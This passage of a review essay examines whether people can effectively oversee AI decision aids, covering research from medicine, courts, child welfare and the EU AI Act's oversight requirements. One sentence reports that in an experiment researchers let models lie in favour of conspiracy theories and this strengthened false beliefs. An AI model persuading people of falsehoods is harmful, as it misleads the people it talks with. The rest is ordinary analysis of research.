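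Evidence over longer periods is less certain. Trattner describes a study that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. After they started using AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. AI use was not randomly assigned, so the estimates depend on assumptions about how the students would have done without it. Trattner also cites a decision-making experiment by Karny and colleagues, which found that AI helped people while they had it and detected no gain or loss afterwards.

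### A lasting change in belief

The strongest evidence that a conversation with an AI can have a lasting benefit comes from research on conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, recruited 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each explained their reasons to GPT-4 Turbo, which replied with evidence against those reasons. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and Nieman Lab reports that the effect lasted undiminished for at least two months.

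The effect occurred even in people with deeply entrenched beliefs. Costello and colleagues report that belief in conspiracy theories the conversation had not covered also fell. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, later work by an overlapping team (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues), extends the finding to antisemitic conspiracy theories, which have a very long history.

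These conversations seem to work because the AI gives evidence. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up in which the AI tried to persuade people without giving counterevidence, and the effect disappeared. The benefit may last because people can still remember the relevant facts when the AI is no longer there. But AI persuasion can also strengthen false beliefs, as it did when researchers let models lie in favour of conspiracy theories.

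An assistant can correct a person's belief about one subject without reducing a bias, which is a tendency that affects many conclusions. Suppose an assistant convinces a radiologist that a certain bright streak on head scans is caused by the scanner, not by a bleed. The radiologist may read such streaks correctly for years and still not look harder for evidence against a first impression on a scan that is difficult for another reason.

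The effect extends to other conspiracy theories, so it is somewhat broader than the correction of a single fact. But people might apply a new general belief, such as that large secret plots are hard to hide, without changing how they test their ideas on other subjects. To show a lasting reduction in confirmation bias, researchers would have to give people unfamiliar questions weeks later and measure whether they search for and weigh evidence more evenly.

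Rani and colleagues came closer to that test. For a month, 67 people judged whether news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. They discussed some items with a GPT-4o chatbot modelled on Costello and colleagues' method, then judged new items alone right afterwards. The chatbot improved accuracy by an average of 21% while people were using it. By the fourth week, their accuracy on the items they judged alone was 15.3% lower than in the first session.

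Rani and colleagues warn that AI may degrade people's ability to detect misinformation, but the evidence for a lasting loss is weak. Accuracy at the start of each session, before people used the chatbot, did not change significantly. People may have made less effort straight after getting help. Trattner also points out that no comparison group went without AI for the month. The more useful finding is that a month of good advice about particular items didn't make people measurably better at judging new ones. The advice was good because the researchers had beforehand removed every item the AI misjudged.

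Correcting particular beliefs can still be valuable in oversight. Sánchez cites research finding that knowledge gaps contributed to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases did. An assistant that permanently fills such gaps could prevent many errors even if it didn't change the overseer's biases.

### Answering, coaching and testing

An overseer who asks an assistant questions should remember some facts afterward, and perhaps a few reusable arguments. The overseer gets little practice in judging cases, because they can finish the task without judging any themselves. Researchers have tested this use far more than any other, and the results range from lasting changes in belief to worse performance as soon as the help ends.

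A coach would let the overseer judge first, then give a hint or point out what they had missed. This should leave the overseer with a method and a better idea of the mistakes they tend to make. The approach is similar to the training games, which kept about three quarters of their effect for two or three months, but a coach could use the overseer's own cases and continue indefinitely.

Most tests of AI coaching come from education. Trattner describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which unrestricted AI help with mathematics left high-school students worse off than students without AI. A version designed to guide students largely avoided this harm. That is encouraging, but avoiding harm is a lower standard than leaving people better off than they would be without AI.

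Other experiments did find gains. In one by Buçinca and colleagues, which Trattner also cites, an AI gave people either contrastive explanations, which compare one choice with another, or explanations of only one side. Those who received contrastive explanations made better decisions on their own afterwards. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a randomised trial in which medical students with a personalised AI learning platform scored 84.47, compared with 81.72 for other students. The platform users also spent 41.5% more time studying each day, which could account for the difference.

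None of these experiments measured whether coaching reduced a cognitive bias in overseers' unaided decisions weeks later. Trattner proposes a design that could be adapted to test this. One group would practise with an AI that gives its verdict first, a second with an AI that shows evidence and asks for their judgment before revealing its verdict, and a third without AI. A fourth group would do something unrelated. After a delay, everyone would judge new cases without AI.

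An assistant could also test the overseer by mixing cases with known answers into the ordinary work, withholding its advice on them and recording what the overseer misses. If it then revealed the answers, the overseer would also get practice and feedback. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate records of performance with and without it. Sánchez proposes similar audits of unaided competence but says they still need validation. The colonoscopy studies show that hospitals can measure unaided performance, but they do not show that regular testing preserves it.

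Such tests need many cases. If a radiologist catches 80% of known bleeds, the 95% margin of error after *n* cases is about

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / *n*)

With 20 cases the margin of error is 18 percentage points, and with 100 it is 8. At two known cases a week, one radiologist would need about a year to reach 100, and even then a loss of 6 points could easily go unnoticed. Ten radiologists would reach 100 between them in five weeks. A hospital could detect a large decline across the department fairly quickly, but would need much longer to find out which radiologists had lost skill.

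## Net effects in medicine, courts and public administration

A hospital or court deciding whether to adopt an AI tool needs to know how its staff perform with the tool's usual mix of good and bad advice, compared with no tool. Experiments that plant errors in the AI's advice, such as those by Dratsch, Qazi and their colleagues, cannot measure this. Other researchers have left the AI's accuracy unchanged and measured its overall effect on people's performance.

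### Better than people alone, worse than the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

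The table gives the effect of combining people and AI as Hedges' *g*. Every row except the first compares the combination with either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

| Comparison | Effect of combining (*g*) |
|---|---|
| All results, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| All results, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 |
| Decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other content | +0.19 (not significant) |
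| Tasks where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| Tasks where AI was better alone | −0.54 |

People performed better with AI than without it, by a medium to large amount, but on average the combination did not outperform the better of the human or the AI by itself. An organisation that cared only about accuracy would usually have done better to use the stronger of the two alone.

Using the higher of the human and AI scores as the baseline makes the combinations look slightly worse than they are. When people and AI are about equally good, chance decides which scores higher in an experiment, and the higher score tends to be a little too high. This bias is unlikely to explain most of the shortfall in tasks where AI was better, which is more than twice the average shortfall.

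Two tasks from one experiment illustrate the pattern. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. People judging the hotel reviews would have gained 18 percentage points by copying the AI, but they gained only 14 because they sometimes overruled it when it was right.

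Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. Only three of the experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Their results were slightly positive but far too few to be conclusive. In most later tests, people working with language models did not outperform the better of the two working alone.

Most of these experiments predate today's language models. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, more decisions will move from the second-last row of the table to the last. AI advice can then improve a person's decisions more while leaving the person and AI together further behind the AI alone.

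### Physicians with a language model

The trial by Goh and colleagues, in which GPT-4 barely helped physicians but scored 92% alone, fits the last row. Graders gave marks for listing plausible diagnoses, stating the evidence for and against each one, and proposing next steps, so the 92% is not the share of patients GPT-4 diagnosed correctly. A model that writes fluent, complete answers has an advantage on such a test. The researchers had also refined the prompt they used, while the physicians wrote their own.

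The trial could not rule out a moderate benefit, since the 95% confidence interval for the effect of access ran from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access to it, but this estimate was also uncertain (interval 2 to 30) because it was based on three runs through six cases.

Later trials have been somewhat more favourable. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, cite one that found a modest improvement when physicians used GPT-4 on cases that unfolded in stages. They add that the benefit may depend on training physicians to use AI, or on building it into their work, rather than on access alone.

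Their own study tested an assistant that listens to a consultation and continuously updates a list of possible diagnoses and a list of questions the doctor could ask. Thirteen Spanish family doctors each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose cases the researchers had chosen to be difficult. A computer decided at random which consultations had the assistant. At the end of each consultation, the doctor submitted up to three diagnoses.

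After statistical adjustment, the correct diagnosis was among the three in 62.3% of consultations without the assistant and 74.6% with it. The improvement in the doctor's first choice was smaller and not statistically significant. The assistant seems to have helped doctors more with listing the correct diagnosis than with ranking it first.

The published counts also give a rough estimate of how much good advice helped and how much bad advice hurt. The table shows how often the doctor's first diagnosis was correct. In the consultations without the assistant, the software still produced suggestions, but the doctor never saw them.

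| Assistant's main suggestion | Doctor didn't see it | Doctor saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 64% (47 of 73) | 82% (73 of 89) |
| Wrong | 30% (14 of 47) | 12% (6 of 51) |
| All consultations | 51% | 56% |

Correct suggestions added about 18 points and wrong ones removed about 18, so the assistant had to be right just over half the time to improve the first diagnosis. It was right in 64% of the consultations where doctors saw its suggestions, which gives a small net benefit. The size of the loss from wrong suggestions is uncertain, because that row has only 51 and 47 consultations.

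The hidden suggestions also prevent the common mistake of counting every error that doctors share with the assistant as overreliance. When doctors saw a wrong suggestion, their first diagnosis matched it 57% of the time. But doctors who never saw the suggestion made the same error 40% of the time, because a misleading case can fool both doctors and the assistant. Only the difference of about 17 points could be due to the assistant, and it was not statistically significant.

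Doctors gained most from the assistant on the hardest quarter of cases, where they did 44 points better, and did 8 points worse with it on the easiest quarter. This would be important for deciding when to use the assistant, but the researchers defined difficulty by how often doctors without it had failed. With about three such consultations per case, some cases looked hard by chance, and results on those would have improved on a second try with or without AI. Results would likewise have worsened on cases that looked easy by chance.

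The comparison also favoured the assistant because doctors without it could not look anything up, whereas Goh and colleagues' physicians could use their normal references. One of the study's listed affiliations is Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. The study found no significant difference between doctors with the assistant and the assistant alone, so it is no evidence of complementarity either.

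### A chatbot that talks to the patient first

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 2,069 real patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Before seeing the specialist, two thirds of the patients spent about three and a half minutes with a chatbot that asked about their symptoms. The chatbot then wrote a report for the specialist with a medical history, a possible diagnosis and suggested tests. For the remaining patients, the specialist got a report with only their age and sex.

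Consultations were 28.7% shorter when the patient had used the chatbot alone (3.1 minutes instead of 4.4). Patients found communication easier, and specialists valued the reports much more than the usual ones. However, these patients spent more time in total describing their problem than the others did, so some of the time saved in the consultation had shifted to the chatbot session.

The researchers then checked whether specialists were copying the chatbot. They trained a classifier to tell from a specialist's notes whether the patient had used the chatbot, and it did little better than guessing. The notes for the two groups of patients also did not differ significantly in any of five areas, including diagnosis, tests and treatment. Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that specialists did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

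The evidence is weaker than that, because copied notes will look like ordinary ones if the chatbot writes what specialists would write anyway. The chatbot could also have changed individual diagnoses in different directions without changing the overall mix. Its reports agreed with the specialist's diagnosis in 66.7% of cases and seldom contradicted it. In most of the remaining cases, the specialist's notes left the diagnosis blank. The agreement could mean that both were right or that specialists accepted what they had read.

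The specialists' answers suggest the chatbot had some influence on them. Of the 111, 72 said it was useful for their clinical decisions, and 63 of those 72 named its preliminary diagnoses as one of its most valuable features. The specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading each report. The trial is good evidence that an assistant can save time in a busy hospital, but a comparison of notes cannot show whether diagnoses got better or worse.

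### When AI alone outperforms the physician

By late 2026, AI could outdiagnose general physicians working alone, at least on simulated cases. In October, *Science* published a Microsoft study of a system called MAI-DxO. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A program called an orchestrator has the AI simulate a panel of clinical experts.
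2. The panel decides what to ask the patient and what to look for in the physical examination.
3. It orders tests, considers the results and orders more if needed.
4. It revises its possible diagnoses throughout.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the work, used a separate model as a gatekeeper that revealed a finding only when the physician or the AI requested it. This made the test harder than diagnosing from a written summary that included all the facts.

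According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO was right on 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians were right on 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. References raised the physicians' score by 14 points, about as much as the assistant raised the Spanish doctors' score, which suggests how much the ban on looking things up may have inflated the assistant's measured benefit.

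Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that, in a separate study, an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians.

These results weaken the most common argument for human review, that a physician will catch the AI's mistakes. If a physician and MAI-DxO made independent errors on the difficult cases, the physician alone would be right in about 6 of every 100 cases (36% × 17%), and the AI alone in about 53 (83% × 64%). When only one of them was right, it would be the physician about one time in ten, or closer to one in five on the emergency cases.

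A physician who could recognise those 6 cases would raise accuracy from 83% to 89%, but one who overruled the AI whenever they disagreed would bring it back down to 36%. Review improves the diagnosis only if the physician has a better reason to overrule the AI than disagreeing with it. For example, they might know that a laboratory mixed up two samples, or notice that the patient's account doesn't match the record.

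The study does not refute other arguments for review. The cases were simulations, and EconoTimes notes that the physicians worked individually, without the specialist colleagues they would normally consult. Care also involves more than a correct diagnosis. Dr David Reich of Mount Sinai, who was not involved in the OpenAI study, told NPR that outcomes in real medicine are subtler and that the open question was how to introduce such a model in ways that improve care (The Public's Radio, *In real world test an AI model did better than ER doctors*).

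In a study Microsoft plans at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. To find out whether physician review of the AI's diagnoses helps, researchers would also need a group of physicians who can see and change those diagnoses.

### Risk scores in court

Courts in many parts of the United States have used risk scores for years. A typical score combines a defendant's age, criminal record and missed court dates into an estimate of how likely they are to miss court or be arrested again. The judge sees the score and makes the decision.

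In *Disparate Interactions*, Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019) asked online workers to predict, from short descriptions of real defendants, whether each would miss court or be arrested before trial. Workers who also saw a risk score predicted more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than the score alone, and they could not tell how accurate they or the score had been. The score raised their estimates more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white defendants, so the way people respond to a score can widen a racial gap.

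The participants were not judges, and nobody's freedom depended on their answers. Field studies of judges have a different problem, because researchers cannot observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. They have to estimate it, often by comparing defendants who happened to get stricter judges with those who got more lenient ones.

Kentucky made a risk score a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Megan Stevenson (2018) found a large change in how judges set bail but only a small increase in releases. Both effects faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime rose slightly. A tool's first-year effect can therefore be a poor guide to its lasting effect.

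Judges in Virginia responded to risk scores by giving longer sentences to high-risk defendants and shorter ones to low-risk defendants. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending. One reason was that judges went easier on young defendants, whose risk of reoffending is high. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because young people are less to blame, so the judges may have been applying a value the score left out, though their leniency looks like an error if the only aim is to predict crime.

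Other overrides do look like errors. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang estimated that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges did no better than chance. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that it lacked and to overreact less to striking events.

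The best test of what a score adds is a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether the judge saw the score in each case. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, found that seeing the score did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate. But the algorithm's recommendations alone would generally have been worse than the judge's decisions, and would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often on non-white defendants.

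The two bail studies have conflicting findings on whether judges or algorithms make better decisions, but they used different algorithms, courts and methods. So a court cannot assume from either study that its own judges' overrides are mistakes or improvements. It would first have to decide which overrides reflect a value judgment rather than a different prediction, and then test the overrides.

### Officials and stereotypes

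Public officials might follow an algorithm selectively, accepting its advice when it matches a stereotype and ignoring it otherwise. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) call this "selective adherence". They tested for it in the Netherlands with decisions about teachers' jobs, varying whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert.

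In an experiment with 904 people, participants were more likely to follow advice about a teacher if it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. The effect did not appear when the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants.

The civil servants took part shortly after a national scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it, and the civil servants may have differed from the earlier participants in other ways. The evidence for this bias is stronger for people in general than for officials.

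None of the team's three experiments found that people deferred more to an algorithm than to a human expert. This matches the finding that wrong advice misled physicians by a similar amount whichever source they thought it came from. People may treat bad advice the same way whether it comes from a machine or a person, but neither result shows that they resist it.

Evidence from child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more encouraging. They answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and use a risk score to help decide which to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the software show wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

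Unlike many participants in the earlier experiments, the workers had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, so a badly wrong score could conflict with what they already knew. Errors from a technical fault may also be easier to notice than errors the algorithm makes when it works as designed.

Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) later studied four years of decisions from the same hotline. They estimated that the gap between the shares of Black and white children selected for investigation would have been 20% if the algorithm had decided alone. With the workers deciding, it was 9%. This shows that human review can reduce an algorithm's disparities as well as add to them, although a smaller gap does not prove that the workers chose the right families.

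### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the developers of high-risk systems, known in the Act as providers, to design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias
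- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Separate confirmation is sensible because pairs who monitored an automated aid together made about as many errors as people working alone.

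The wording on automation bias requires a provider only to enable overseers to be aware of the bias, not to show that overseers resist it. Warnings and reminders have had mixed results, which suggests that awareness alone is not enough.

The legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier make a similar criticism in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). They point out that the bias also depends on interface design and on working conditions, such as how much time the overseer has. A provider has limited control over a hospital's workload. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, and propose that technical standards for the Act draw on research into what reduces the bias.

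There is now more time to write those standards. The duties for high-risk systems in fields such as justice and public benefits were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the old deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The delay covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

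Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The first date would normally apply to a court's risk score, and the second to a scan-reading tool that counts as part of a medical device. Organisations that provide or use AI already have a separate duty to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy.

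### Whether a duty to oversee can do harm

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examines 41 such policies from around the world and objects to them. The evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies expect, such as spotting an algorithm's errors and correcting its biases. Green argues that the policies therefore make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable. An agency can adopt a tool that it could not otherwise have defended, and if something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

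Oversight could lower the error rate and still increase the harm if an agency adopts software only because people will review its output. Suppose software wrongly flags 10% of benefit claims as fraudulent. The agency would not let it run alone, but approves it on condition that an official reviews every flag. If officials catch a fifth of the wrong flags, then in 100,000 claims they prevent 2,000 false accusations. The remaining 8,000 would not have occurred if the agency had rejected the software.

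Gaube and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They reply that oversight should not depend on one person approving one output at a time. For example, a radiologist might correct individual reports, developers might look for patterns across thousands of them, and a compliance officer might have the authority to demand changes. They would judge the whole arrangement by whether it makes harm rarer or less severe.

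They also distinguish three goals that a general duty to oversee combines. The least demanding is for the human to take over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. Detecting the AI's errors is harder, and the hardest goal is for the human and AI together to perform better than either could alone. Most of the evidence against oversight concerns error detection and joint performance. An official who cannot improve on an algorithm's ordinary decisions may still keep a service running when the algorithm breaks down, if they have stayed in practice.

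In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that, besides correcting errors, a person can be there to justify a decision, treat the people it affects with dignity or be accountable for it. Someone who loses benefits may want to explain their situation to an official who has the power to change the outcome, even if the software is more accurate. Review can therefore be worthwhile even when it fails to improve accuracy. Green's concern about blame still applies, because making someone accountable for errors they cannot detect is unfair to them and doesn't protect anyone else.

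The Allegheny studies challenge Green's first step more directly, since the workers overrode wrong scores and reduced a disparity. But the studies cover only one workforce, which had good information about each case. The judges could also override the algorithm, and their overrides were no better than chance. The evidence supports a narrower version of the claim, that nobody should assume people can oversee an algorithm until someone has checked that they can.

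Green proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and present evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead. The demand for evidence is strict but not unrealistic. Dane County produced such evidence by randomly choosing which cases came to the judge with a score. A benefits office or hospital could do the same during a trial period.
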